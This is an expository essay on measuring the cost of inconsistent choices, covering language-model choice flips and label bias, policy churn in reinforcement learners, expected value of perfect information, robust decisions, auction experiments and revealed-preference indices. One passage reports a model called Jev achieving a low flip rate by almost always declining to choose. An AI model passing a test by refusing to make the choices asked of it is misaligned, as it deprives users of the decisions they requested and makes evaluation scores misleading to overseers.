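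In those cases, Qwen3-4B's choice depended on the position of the options, while the size of the reward and the format of the labels had almost no effect. A tester who swapped the options only in prompts without a deadline would therefore have missed the problem. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored at least 95 per cent at choosing an option that could pay out. But the smaller Claude models were following a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

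In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) test whether labels affect language models' choices. They start from the random utility model, in which an agent picks the option with the highest sum of utility and a random shock. A language model scores each possible next word and picks higher-scoring words more often, and Buchanan and Foster show that this rule is mathematically a random utility model. Two labels for the same thing should have the same utility, so the model should pick each half the time.

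They gave twelve models 170 menus in which options A and B were the same investment portfolio. With P(A) and P(B) for the probabilities of the two answers, their index is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

A model that picks A three times in four scores 0.5, and one that always picks the same letter scores 0. Seven of the twelve models scored below 0.02. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored highest, at 0.836.

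A high score on this index doesn't show that a model chooses well, because a model that chose by coin toss would score 1. Llama 3.1 also responded the least to what was in the portfolios. An extra percentage point of expected return changed its scores about a fortieth as much as it changed those of Gemma 4, a Google model whose index was 0.000. When the researchers averaged over both positions to remove the bias, all twelve models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk to one that was worse on both.

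None of these three tests measures the utility lost when choices flip. Mikaelson and colleagues measure how far the point of indifference moves. Rios-Sialer and colleagues come closest, because they count choices of investments that pay out after the deadline and so are worth nothing by then, but they don't measure how much utility each choice loses. Buchanan and Foster argue that the label bias has no economic consequence, since the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way. That is true of identical portfolios, but a test that uses only identical portfolios can't measure how much utility the bias would lose if the options differed.

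### Flips near ties

If small errors cause flips, flips should be most common when the agent finds the options almost equally good. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in people's moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, they asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, and 404 people gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

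The researchers used each person's answers to the other pairs to estimate how much weight they gave each feature and, from those weights, the score they implicitly gave each patient. A pair counted as difficult if the two scores were close, and people's answers were less stable for difficult pairs. This measure has a weakness, because someone who answers erratically will get small estimated weights, which pushes all their scores together. But the six repeated pairs show the same pattern without using the scores. Answers were steadier when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient than when the features were evenly split.

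Some of these changes may have been improvements that came from thinking more about the problem. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system trained on such answers should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness or inattention. Both kinds of change count equally toward the flip rate.

*Consider, Then Choose* reports a similar pattern in decision models. To measure a model's certainty without the effect of order, the researchers showed it one option at a time. They then gave it the full list in two different orders and compared its choices. The choice changed over a third of the time when the model's certainty was below 0.8, about 17 per cent of the time when it was between 0.9 and 0.999, and 7 per cent of the time when it was above 0.999.

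These are near-ties in the agent's own estimates, and the options may differ greatly in true value. A model that rates two answers to a factual question almost equally can switch from the right one to the wrong one. The switch loses little utility only if the estimates are roughly correct.

### Policy churn in game-playing programs

Before these tests of language models, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues at DeepMind found a surprising number of flips in programs that learn to play video games (*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, 2022). These programs use a neural network to estimate the value of each action in each state of a game. The *greedy action* is the one with the highest estimate. During training, the program repeatedly updates its network using a small batch of past experience. The researchers compared the greedy actions before and after a single update.

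In a typical program playing Atari games, each update changed the greedy action in about 10 per cent of states. The researchers called this *policy churn*. They had asked more than 50 specialists how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. At the observed rate, a program that makes ten million updates changes its greedy action about a million times in the average state. Late in training, when the program's scores had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5 per cent of states.

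One possible explanation was that the program was switching between actions that do the same thing. In Pong, for example, the full set has 18 actions, but the player can only move up, move down or stay still. The researchers found that most changes were not between equivalent actions. Even when they gave the program three copies of every action, it did not switch mainly between copies.

Small action gaps explained more of the churn. When the researchers widened the gaps with a training method that lowers the estimated values of all actions except the best, churn fell substantially. This fits the stability radius of half the action gap, which *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (2026) also derives for learners of this general kind.

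In Catch, a simple game where the player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball, the researchers could calculate the true values. Late in training, most of the changes were in states where the true gap was zero, such as when the ball was still high and the player had plenty of time.

The scores can stay the same even though most changes are between actions that do different things, because such actions can still be worth the same. For example, a player may be able to reach a square by going up and then left or by going left and then up. Schaul and colleagues did not measure how much each change reduced the score in the Atari games, but the flat scores late in training suggest that the overall loss was small.

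Churn can also help a program learn by leading it to try different actions. Programs of this kind usually make some random moves to explore, but many did well without them. When the researchers also removed most of the churn from play, by having the program act on an older copy of its network, performance often collapsed.

Later work found that churn can also do harm. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn*, argue that unintended changes in the value estimates alter the policy, which distorts the next update, so errors build up. They added a penalty for changing the network's outputs in states outside the current batch, which improved scores in most of the tasks they tried. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes a program in a small maze that changed its policy immediately based on poor value estimates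 and later forgot much of what it had learned. A version that waited for the estimates to settle found the optimal policy. So a high flip rate during training may mean that a program is exploring usefully or learning badly, and researchers need its scores to tell which.

### An agent that never changes its choice

A third driver takes the coast road every morning regardless of the traffic. This driver never flips, so scores better on choice stability than both P and Q, but loses 1,300 minutes over 100 trips, compared with Q's 50.

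Real systems can pass the test in this way. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, a model called Jev had a flip rate of only 1 per cent because it almost always declined to choose between the groups. Schaul and colleagues compared three training runs on the Atari game Freeway. One learned to play well, while the other two, which collapsed to a score of zero, had much less churn.

A steady choice may also come from a fixed rule other than maximising expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues gave models scenarios in which a bad result would trigger a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge. The models cautiously turned down gambles with a higher expected value, and rewording the prompt hardly changed their choices. The researchers suggest that models choose consistently whenever a scenario leads them to apply a single rule, whatever that rule is.

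A tester can identify the driver who always takes the coast road by adding changes that *should* alter the choice. If a reliable report shows that the bridge is jammed and will take 40 minutes, a good driver switches from the bridge to the tunnel. The coast-road driver ignores the report and fails the test.

Now suppose a driver always picks the slowest road. Normally this is the coast road, at 35 minutes. When the bridge is jammed, it is the bridge, at 40 minutes, so this driver also responds to the report. It takes a much larger error to change this driver's choice than the good driver's, because the coast road is normally 12.5 minutes slower than the tunnel, while the bridge is only half a minute faster than the tunnel. To fail this driver, the tester has to know which road is best, and that requires a utility function.

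### What flips can tell a tester

A tester can still learn a lot from flips without knowing the agent's utility function. If the answers to identical requests vary, the agent is noisy, and asking it several times and taking the most common answer may help. If the answers change only when the options are reordered, repeating the same question will not remove the bias. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, combining answers helped because it averaged over different orders of the options, not because it averaged out the noise between identical requests.

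Flips also show how predictable the agent is. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that if a model's choices depend on irrelevant details, its results on a benchmark won't predict its behaviour even within the benchmark. Predictability matters most to people who have to plan around an agent, such as the colleague waiting at the bridge for a lift.

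## Weighing each changed choice by what it costs

A tester who has a utility function can put a price on each flip. For an agent that picks the best option when nothing disturbs it,

average regret = flip rate × average regret per flip

Driver P has thirty times driver Q's flip rate, but a flip by Q loses 5,000 times as much utility, so P has the lower average regret. Choice stability uses only the flip rate. A program with heavy policy churn can keep a steady score because most of its flips lose almost no utility, which is also why P arrives on time.

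The formula works only if the agent starts from the best option. The driver who always takes the coast road would save 12.5 minutes if a garbled report made them take the tunnel instead, so this flip raises utility. For an agent like this, the tester has to compare the utility of the choice before and after each flip, and also count the regret on trips without a flip.

### What it is worth to know a number

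Medical decision analysts reached the same product through *sensitivity analysis*, which tests how far a recommendation depends on numbers that nobody knows exactly. Suppose the driver doesn't know the long-run chance of a jam on the bridge, but thinks 5 per cent and 15 per cent equally likely. The average is 10 per cent, which gives the bridge an expected time of 22 minutes, still less than the tunnel's 22.5. If the driver learned that the true chance was 15 per cent, the bridge's expected time would rise to 23 minutes, and switching to the tunnel would save half a minute. If the true chance was 5 per cent, the driver would stay with the bridge and gain nothing. Knowing the true chance would therefore save an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 minutes a trip.

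This quantity is the *expected value of perfect information* about a parameter, or EVPI. It is the expected utility of choosing after learning the parameter, minus the expected utility of choosing now. Write ξ (xi) for the parameter, a* for the option that is best now, and a*(ξ) for the option that is best once ξ is known. Then

EVPI(ξ) = average over ξ of [V(a*(ξ)) − V(a*)], with both values worked out for the known ξ

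The difference in brackets is zero whenever learning ξ leaves the choice as it was. Only the values of ξ that change the choice add anything to the average. Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, use this to split the EVPI in two:

EVPI(ξ) = probability that the best option changes × average payoff forgone when it does

The forgone payoff is what the decision-maker would lose by sticking with a*.

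Suppose a doctor is choosing a treatment without knowing the patient's exact weight or whether the patient is allergic to a certain drug. Learning the weight would change the best treatment 40 per cent of the time, and each change would add 0.1 weeks of life on average. Learning about the allergy would change it only 2 per cent of the time, but each change would add 20 weeks on average. The expected gain is 40% × 0.1 = 0.04 weeks from learning the weight and 2% × 20 = 0.4 weeks from learning about the allergy. The allergy therefore matters ten times as much, even though it changes the decision far less often.

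Similarly, a reliable report each morning on whether the bridge is jammed would change the driver's choice only one day in ten, but on those days taking the tunnel saves 17.5 minutes. The report therefore saves an average of 1.75 minutes a trip. Knowing the long-run chance of a jam would change the choice half the time but save only a seventh as much.

These cases differ from a stability test. The EVPI measures the utility lost when an agent lacks the information to make a switch it should make, while regret under perturbation measures the utility lost when it makes a switch it shouldn't. The arithmetic is the same, and in both cases counting switches can give the wrong ranking.

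Felli and Hazen set their measure against three older ones, each of which we can try on the long-run chance of a jam:

- *Distance to a threshold.* The bridge stops being the best road at 12.5 per cent, which is close to the driver's estimate of 10, so the decision looks sensitive.
- *Range of value.* The bridge's expected time runs from 21 to 23 minutes as the chance goes from 5 to 15 per cent.
- *Probability of a changed decision.* This is 50 per cent, which sounds alarming.

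None of the three shows that the driver has only 15 seconds at stake. The range of value can mislead most, because a parameter may raise or lower the value of every option together. Roadworks outside the driver's house might add anything from nothing to half an hour to the journey, but they delay all three routes equally. Knowing the delay in advance would therefore never change the choice of road, so its EVPI is zero. Felli and Hazen conclude that the question to ask is "How likely and with what effect?"

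A year earlier, Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, re-examined three decision problems from the medical literature. They argued that measures based on how likely a decision is to change can greatly overstate a problem's sensitivity, because the accompanying change in payoff is often small.

### A treatment decision for throat cancer

The 1999 paper works through a published analysis of treatments for cancer of the pyriform sinus, a part of the throat. The options were surgery, radiation and combinations of the two. The payoff was quality-adjusted weeks of survival, in which a week in poor health counts for less than a week in good health. At the analysts' best estimates, surgery followed by radiation had the highest payoff, with 108 additional weeks.

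The original analysts varied one or two parameters at a time and looked for values at which another treatment became the best. They judged the recommendation quite sensitive to how much a combined treatment improves the chance of disease-free survival, and somewhat sensitive to the risk of dying in surgery, the chance of disease-free survival after surgery, and the quality of life after surgery and after radiation.

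Felli and Hazen gave the uncertain parameters probability distributions, most of which peaked at the original estimate and had 95 per cent of their probability inside the range that the original analysts had thought plausible. They then estimated the EVPIs by simulation. Knowing every parameter perfectly was worth 6.066 weeks, or 5.62 per cent of the 108. Knowing any one of the five parameters that the original analysts had called sensitive was worth less than 1.2 per cent, or under 1.3 weeks.

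Counting threshold crossings flagged five parameters with little at stake and missed the most valuable single parameter, the chance of disease-free survival after radiation. Felli and Hazen do not list it among the parameters the original analysts varied. Together with the quality of life after radiation, it was worth 3.29 per cent of the baseline, or about 3.6 weeks. Together with the risk of dying in surgery, it was worth 2.95 per cent, or about 3.2 weeks.

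The information values of single parameters don't add up to the value of learning them together. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 8 + X + Y, where X and Y are independent and each equally likely to be +1.5 or −1.5. Even if we learn that X is +1.5, B has an expected value of only 9.5 and we stay with A, so learning X alone is worth nothing. The same is true of Y. If we learn both, one time in four B is worth 11 and we gain 1 by switching, so learning the pair is worth 0.25. Five small values in the cancer study therefore don't prove that the five parameters matter little as a group. The value of learning every parameter at once does set an upper limit on the value of learning any group of them.

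The results also depend on distributions that Felli and Hazen built from the ranges and informal comments in the original article, and on treating the parameters as independent, which they thought unlikely to affect the comparison. They don't claim to know whether six weeks is a lot. The 5.62 per cent figure seemed significant to them, but they were unsure about the two pairs at around 3 per cent and left the final judgement to the decision maker. They give that person a figure in weeks of life, which is easier to judge than a distance from a threshold.

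### When the model itself is wrong

An analyst who computes an EVPI assumes the model is correct and treats only its parameters as uncertain. In *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, Watson and Holmes (2015) consider what happens when the model is also wrong. They mainly argue that the consequences depend on the decision. For example, treating exponentially distributed data as normal may do little harm when a statistician is estimating the mean from a large sample, but a lot of harm when estimating the probability that a value falls in a particular interval.

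Abraham and Cadre's dam example shows how much the consequences can differ. Suppose the engineer wrongly models peak water levels with a normal distribution instead of an exponential one, both with a mean and standard deviation of 2 metres. The engineer then puts the chance of a peak above 8 metres at 0.13 per cent, when it is really 1.8 per cent.

This error in the model hardly matters for the dam. Each extra metre of height costs 10 units and prevents 100 units of damage when the water reaches it, so the best height is the level that the water exceeds one time in ten. The two distributions almost agree at that level, so the engineer builds to 4.56 metres instead of 4.61 and wastes less than 0.005 units. But if the damage were 10,000 units per metre, the engineer would need the level that the water exceeds one time in a thousand, and would build to 8.2 metres instead of 13.8. The same error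 would then raise the expected cost from about 158 units to 417.

To test a decision against many wrong models, Watson and Holmes draw a neighbourhood around the analyst's model and look for the distribution inside it that is worst for a given action. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they come apart. For the driver, whose model gives a 10 per cent chance of a jam, the divergence of a rival chance p is

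p × ln(p/0.1) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/0.9)

A neighbourhood with a radius of 0.01 includes jam chances of up to about 14.5 per cent. At that chance the bridge takes 22.9 minutes on average and the tunnel is better. The driver's decision fails the test of choice stability, since a model well inside the neighbourhood reverses it. Yet a driver who ignores the problem and stays with the bridge loses at most 0.4 minutes a trip under any model in the neighbourhood.

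The neighbourhood must be limited in size, because as it grows, the method approaches the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to assume the worst possible outcome for every action. A driver who followed Wald's rule would treat the bridge as always jammed, regardless of the record. Watson and Holmes reject the rule because of this extreme pessimism.

In *Nonparametric Bayesian clay for robust decision bricks*, a published discussion of the method, Robert and Rousseau (2016) doubt that the size of the neighbourhood has any intuitive meaning and think it can only be set case by case. They also warn that with a lot of data, the analyst's beliefs concentrate on a narrow range of parameters, and a neighbourhood of fixed radius around them contains very little else. The largest loss then looks small and the decision looks robust, even if the model is badly wrong. This is a problem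 for judging by loss, because a small worst-case loss is reassuring only to the extent that the neighbourhood covers the ways the model could be wrong.

Robert and Rousseau are more favourable to another proposal, studying the probability that the best decision changes. They find it particularly relevant when there are finitely many options, but are unsure how it would work when the decision is continuous. The dam example suggests one difficulty with continuous decisions. If the mean water level is 2.02 metres instead of 2, the best height rises by about 5 centimetres. Almost any revision of the model changes the best height by some amount, so the probability of a changed decision is close to 1 whether or not the problem is delicate. The regret from keeping the old height is about 0.005 units, and we can still use regret to tell a harmless revision from a harmful one.

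An average can also hide important differences between losses. A 40 per cent chance of losing 0.1 and a 0.2 per cent chance of losing 20 both have an expected loss of 0.04, but few people would consider them equivalent. Watson and Holmes recommend looking at the whole distribution of losses, for example by simulating many cases, sorting the losses from highest to lowest and plotting them. Banks often report just one point on this curve, the *value at risk*, the loss that they exceed with some small probability. This can miss rare, large losses. If an agent loses 20 in 2 per cent of cases and nothing otherwise, its value at risk at the 5 per cent level is zero.

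### The auction dispute

Economists studying first-price auctions disagreed over which of these two ways to judge behaviour. Harrison wanted to judge high bids by how much expected payoff the bidders lost, rather than by how far the bids were from the prediction.

A worked case shows why he thought the high bids were weak evidence against the risk-neutral theory. In the model of Cox and colleagues, a bidder with N − 1 rivals bids

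bid = value × (N − 1) / (N − 1 + r)

where r is 1 for a risk-neutral bidder and smaller for a more cautious one. (The formula holds for all but the highest values.) With four bidders, and with values spread evenly between $0 and $10, a risk-neutral bidder offers 75 per cent of the value and a bidder with r = 0.75 offers 80 per cent. Take a risk-neutral bidder who values the object at $8, against three rivals who each bid 75 per cent. The best bid is $6.00. It wins about 51 per cent of the time and brings in $1.02 on average. A bid of $6.40 wins 62 per cent of the time and brings in $0.99. The bidder is 40 cents away from the predicted bid and loses 3 cents. If the object is worth $4 to the bidder, the same proportional error, $3.20 instead of $3.00, loses a fifth of a cent.

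The replies appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1992. Cox and colleagues had the most direct evidence, from earlier experiments that made errors more expensive by paying winners a multiple of the usual profit. If people overbid because it costs so little, tripling the payoff should move bids back towards the risk-neutral prediction, but it had no significant effect. In later experiments Smith and Walker raised the multiple as high as 20, which would turn our bidder's 3 cents into 60. Bids again did not change significantly, and what movement there was took them further above the prediction. The model with a constant r also predicts no change, because multiplying every payoff by the same number multiplies the utility of every bid by the same factor and leaves the best bid unchanged.

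These experiments are strong evidence against flatness as the cause of overbidding. But at any multiple, the bid of $6.40 still gives up only about 3 per cent of the expected payoff. So Harrison could be right that each bidder loses little, and Cox, Smith and Walker could also be right that the risk-neutral theory misdescribes how people bid.

Cox and colleagues also pointed to large losses in an experiment with five bidders, 20 rounds and raised payoffs, where risk-neutral bidding would have earned $119.28 and the subjects actually earned $42.30. But this comparison seems to change everyone's bids at once. If all four bidders in our example offer 80 per cent of their values instead of 75, the winner keeps 20 per cent of the value instead of 25, and the group's profit falls by a fifth. A single bidder who then went back to 75 per cent would gain only about 3 per cent, because the rivals would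 still be bidding high. Regret compares the options open to one agent, who cannot change the rivals' bids, so it does not include the group's loss from bidding high together, which the large totals measure.

Another participant, Daniel Friedman, objected to how Harrison had measured forgone payoffs, not to measuring them at all. In a passage that Cox and colleagues quote, he noted that by Harrison's reasoning, misbehaviour would count as negligible even if four or more subjects bid at random between zero and their own valuations. He proposed a different measure of the loss.

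John Kagel and Alvin Roth sided with Harrison but analysed the bids themselves. They compared low, middle and high values and found that bids deviated proportionally less from the risk-neutral prediction as values rose. A higher value brings a better chance of winning and makes an error cost more, so this pattern is expected if people take care only when errors are expensive. Cox and colleagues replied that their own model also predicts a smaller deviation at high values, where the bid curve bends. They conceded that no standard model explains the bids at low values. When the value drawn was below about $2 on a $10 scale, a minority of their subjects made "throwaway bids" at or near zero, or bid at or above the value, apparently because they had so little chance of winning.

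Some of the evidence that Cox and colleagues cite therefore fits the idea that people make larger errors when those errors lose them little money. For example, in a 1960 bargaining experiment, Sidney Siegel and Lawrence Fouraker increased the difference in payoff between the predicted outcome and its neighbours. Outcomes became much less scattered, while the theory's prediction held up in both conditions. Smith and Walker built a model in which people put more effort into a decision when more depends on it, so their bids vary less around the best one. The small loss from an error can explain why bids scatter, but it explains much less well why they lie above the prediction on average and stay there when the stakes are twenty times higher.

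The dispute spread to experiments on how people search for a good offer. Harrison and Peter Morgan asked how poor their subjects' perception would have to be for their behaviour to be consistent with the optimal strategy. This uses the 2δ bound in reverse, starting with a loss and inferring the misjudgement that would explain it. Cox and colleagues objected that this leaves the search theory itself untested. Nobody had worked out what a searcher with limited perception would do, and there is no reason to think that such a searcher would follow the standard strategy plus or minus a margin.

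In another article, Harrison argued that most of the supposed violations of expected utility theory he examined fail a requirement of *dominance*. The reward for the predicted choice has to exceed the reward for the alternatives by more than some threshold, which stands for what people can notice or care about. He acknowledged that some choice other than the best will always fall within the threshold, however small it is, and called this a "nihilist's dilemma". In practice people choose in steps, such as whole cents, which often removes the problem, but it remains for the bidder with a value of $8. A bid of $6.01 loses about two-thousandths of a cent, which is too little for a person to notice, as are the losses from several of the bids beyond it.

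### Choosing the best of several systems

Engineers and statisticians face the same choice of criterion when they use noisy trials to pick the best of several systems, such as factory layouts, versions of a program or routes to work. Three measures of a selection procedure are common. The *probability of correct selection* is the chance that it picks the single best system. The *probability of good selection* is the chance that it picks an ε-optimal one. The *expected opportunity cost* is the expected regret of whatever it picks.

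Suppose three procedures for choosing a road make different mistakes, and ε is one minute.

| Mistake the procedure makes | Correct selection | Good selection | Expected opportunity cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time, a road 0.01 minutes slower than the best | 50% | 100% | 0.005 |
| One time in ten, a road 1.1 minutes slower | 90% | 90% | 0.11 |
| One time in a hundred, a road 13 minutes slower | 99% | 99% | 0.13 |

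The procedure that sometimes loses 13 minutes is the best of the three by correct selection and the worst by opportunity cost. Under good selection, the harmless procedure ranks first, but the rare 13-minute mistake still ranks above the more frequent 1.1-minute one, because every loss above ε counts as one failure, whatever its size. An employer who never wants a worker to be 13 minutes late might reject the first procedure whatever its scores on these measures, and judge procedures by their largest possible loss instead.

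### How many trials each criterion needs

The three criteria also require different amounts of evidence. Suppose the driver knows that the tunnel takes 22.5 minutes but has to learn the bridge's average by trying it. With a jam one day in ten, single trips over the bridge have a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so the average of n trips has a standard error of 6/√n minutes. The driver picks the wrong road if that average is above 22.5 minutes, half a minute more than the true mean.

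To pick the right road 95 per cent of the time, the driver needs a gap of at least 1.645 standard errors. With Δ for the gap,

n = (1.645 × 6 / Δ)²

For a gap of 0.5 minutes this gives about 390 trips, or a year and a half of working days. If the tunnel took 22.05 minutes, the gap would be 0.05 minutes and the driver would need about 39,000 trips, which is more than 150 years. The standard error would have to be ten times smaller, and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of trips, so that takes a hundred times as many trips. If the two roads are exactly tied, no number of trips is enough.

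Good selection takes far fewer trips. If ε is one minute and the gap is smaller than that, both roads count as good and the driver doesn't need to try either. If the gap is larger, the formula with Δ = 1 gives at most about 98 trips, so that many are enough whatever the gap is.

For opportunity cost, we can use the upper bound on the expected loss from random error, which is 0.17 standard errors when there are two options. To keep the expected loss to at most 0.1 minutes, the driver needs 0.17 × 6/√n ≤ 0.1, which takes about 104 trips, again regardless of the gap.

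Under either of these criteria, the number of trips needed still follows an inverse-square law, so halving the tolerance quadruples it. But the judge sets the tolerance and can therefore calculate the number of trips before starting, whereas under correct selection that number depends on a gap that nobody knows in advance and that may be zero. Comparing more systems requires more trips under all three criteria, because each added system is another chance for a poor one to look good by luck.

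### Near-ties in the loss that remains

Near-ties can still matter when we judge by loss. Each adds little, but together they may account for nearly all the remaining loss after many trials. The next table uses the normal approximation to compare the tunnel at 22.5 minutes with the tunnel at 22.05.

| Trips tried | Gap 0.5: wrong choice | Gap 0.5: expected loss | Gap 0.05: wrong choice | Gap 0.05: expected loss |
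|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.2% | 6.1 seconds | 46.7% | 1.4 seconds |
| 400 | 4.8% | 1.4 seconds | 43.4% | 1.3 seconds |
| 1,600 | 0.04% | 0.01 seconds | 36.9% | 1.1 seconds |

After 100 trips, the wider gap causes over four times as much expected loss as the narrow one, but after 1,600 trips it causes less than an eightieth as much. By then the driver almost never picks the worse road when the gap is wide, but still does little better than guessing when the roads are nearly equal.

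The same thing happens across a large collection of decisions. Suppose many drivers face pairs of roads whose gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 10 minutes, and each driver's estimate of the gap has a standard error s. To get the average loss, we add up Δ × Φ(−Δ/s) over all the gaps, weighted by how common each gap is. If f is the density of gaps near zero, here 0.1 per minute, the sum comes to

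average loss ≈ f × s² / 4

After 400 trips, s is 0.3 minutes, so the average loss is about 0.002 minutes, or an eighth of a second. About 92 per cent of that loss comes from the 6 per cent of drivers whose gaps are less than 0.6 minutes.

Quadrupling the trips halves s, which halves the share of drivers who choose the wrong road and cuts the average loss to a quarter. Progress again looks faster when measured by loss. Almost all of the improvement now has to come from the near-ties. A driver who made another 1,200 trial trips would save, on average, a tenth of a second on every later journey.

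## Measuring loss when the agent's utility function is unknown

So far we have measured the utility lost in each flip with a utility function that the judge knew, such as minus the number of minutes a trip takes. But often a judge has only a record of the agent's choices, and any such record fits some utility function, as Grace's example of the twitching creature shows.

Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, gives the even simpler example of a constant utility function, under which every choice is tied for best. The judge must therefore exclude some utility functions before inferring a loss from choices.

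### Assuming that more is better

Economists usually assume that consumers prefer more to less. In Dziewulski's general version, the researcher states which options are objectively better than others and allows only utility functions that agree. For gambles over money, one gamble is objectively better than another if its chance of winning at least a given amount is no lower for every amount and higher for some amount.

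The less a judge assumes about an agent's utility function, the fewer of its choices the judge can count as losses. Suppose the judge assumes only that a driver prefers a quicker trip to a slower one on the same road. This rules out a constant utility function, but a driver who takes the coast road every morning may still have zero regret, even if another road is quicker, because he may value the view of the sea.

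People don't always choose as if more were better. Dziewulski cites a 1997 experiment by Reinhard Sippel in which many participants left part of their budget unspent, although they had an incentive to spend it all. In a 2020 experiment by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, 90 per cent of participants said they wanted to follow the rule about gambles, and 85 per cent of those broke it at least once. So the rule predicts people's choices poorly, but most people accept it as a standard for judging those choices.

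### The generalised axiom of revealed preference

Suppose apples cost $2 a kilo and pears $1, and a shopper buys 4 kilos of apples and 3 of pears for $11. A basket with 3 kilos of apples and 4 of pears would have cost $10, so the shopper could have bought it and spent the remaining dollar on a little more of both fruits. So if more is better and the shopper maximises utility, the basket they bought must have higher utility than the one they passed up.

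The next day the prices are swapped. The shopper now buys 3 kilos of apples and 4 of pears for $11, although yesterday's basket would have cost only $10. By the same reasoning, today's basket must have the higher utility, so no utility function can satisfy both conditions.

An agent who buys basket A when basket B costs no more *reveals* that they like A at least as much as B. These comparisons can form chains, so if the agent also reveals that they like B at least as much as C, they must like A at least as much as C. Under the *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), an agent who has revealed, directly or through a chain, that they like A at least as much as B must never buy B when A costs less. The shopper's purchase on the second day violates GARP.

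Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a record of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous utility function that rises with every good makes each purchase the best one affordable. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the function can then be chosen to be concave as well, so a judge who also assumes concavity excludes no further records.

### Counting the contradictions or pricing them

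GARP gives only a pass or a fail. The *Houtman–Maks index* is the smallest number of choices the judge must drop to make the rest consistent. The shopper made two choices, and dropping either one removes the contradiction, so the index is 1.

Afriat's *critical cost-efficiency index* measures how much money the agent wasted. The judge reduces the agent's budget to a fraction e of what they spent, and counts a basket as passed up only if it cost no more than that. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear (strictly, the upper limit of such values). On both days the shopper spent $11, and the other basket would have cost $10. With e at 10/11, that basket would use up the whole reduced budget, so each purchase shows only that the shopper likes the chosen basket at least as much as the other. The shopper may be indifferent between the two, so the choices no longer contradict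 each other. The index is therefore 10/11, or about 0.909.

Now suppose the shopper's two baskets are almost the same. The shopper buys 3.51 kilos of apples and 3.49 of pears at the first day's prices, and 3.49 of apples and 3.51 of pears at the second day's prices.

| | Baskets (4, 3) and (3, 4) | Baskets (3.51, 3.49) and (3.49, 3.51) |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent each day | $11.00 | $10.51 |
| Cost of the other basket that day | $10.00 | $10.49 |
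| Choices to drop | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Afriat's index | 0.909 | 0.998 |

The two records are equally bad by the count, but the first shopper wasted about 9 per cent of a day's budget and the second about 0.2 per cent.

We can call this money wasted without knowing the shopper's tastes. In the first pair of baskets, one must be at least as good as the other. If it's the one with more pears, the shopper could have bought it on the first day and saved a dollar. If it's the one with more apples, they could have saved a dollar on the second day. So the shopper wasted at least a dollar on one of the two days, whatever their utility function. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, show that this interpretation holds in general. If the index is 0.9, then for every admissible utility function, the agent could have saved about 10 per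 cent or more on at least one purchase and been just as well off. For some admissible function, the agent didn't waste materially more than that on any purchase.

Afriat's index also avoids the objection that Cox and colleagues raised against measuring losses in utility. If we multiply the shopper's utility function by 100, the money they could have saved stays the same.

But the index gives the smallest waste that could explain the record, and the real waste may be far larger. Someone who detests pears but spends every budget on pears alone has an index of 1, because their purchases fit a taste for pears. In an example from Polisson and Quah, a consumer buys one unit each of two goods when both cost $1, and two units of each when both cost $2, for a total of $10. Buying the larger basket when prices were low would have cost $8 in total. This consumer also has an index of 1, since the larger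 purchase might have been for a festival.

### The worst purchase, the total and exact ties

Afriat's index depends on the single worst purchase. Suppose that on 99 of 100 days, pears are more expensive than apples and a shopper buys 3 kilos of apples and 4 of pears. On the remaining day, apples are more expensive and the shopper buys 4 kilos of apples and 3 of pears. Their index is 10/11, the same as if they had bought each basket on 50 days. But the judge has to drop only one choice in the first case and 50 in the second, so the number of dropped choices is more informative here.

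*Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes a measure that divides the total waste on all purchases by total spending. Of the $1,100 spent, the least possible waste is $1 (0.09 per cent) in the first case and $50 (4.5 per cent) in the second. This measure corresponds to average regret, while Afriat's index corresponds to maximum regret.

Andrews points out another weakness: the index can equal 1 even when the record violates GARP. Suppose the shopper buys 4 kilos of apples and 3 of pears on the first day, as before, but 3 of apples and 5 of pears on the second. On the first day the second basket would also have cost $11, so the shopper revealed that they like the first basket at least as much. On the second day they paid $13 for the second basket when the first cost $10, which contradicts this by revealing that they prefer the second. But for any e below 1, the second basket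 no longer counts as affordable on the first day, and the contradiction disappears.

The *money pump index* does register this case. It measures what a trader could earn by buying each basket at the other day's prices and selling it to the shopper at the prices they paid. The trader would make $1 on the first basket and $2 on the second, or 12.5 per cent of the $24 spent. But if the second basket had held 5.01 kilos of pears, it would have cost $11.01 on the first day. The shopper couldn't have afforded it then, so there would be no contradiction, and the index would fall to zero.

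The two indices illustrate the trade-off that *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* proves unavoidable. Afriat's index changes smoothly but can give a perfect score to a record that violates GARP, while the money pump index identifies every violation but can change abruptly. Andrews suggests avoiding the problem by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, so that exact ties practically never occur. Economists also disagree about how to interpret Afriat's index. Andrews thinks the concerns in Federico Echenique's *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) are inherent to the measure, while Polisson and Quah see no difficulty in interpreting it.

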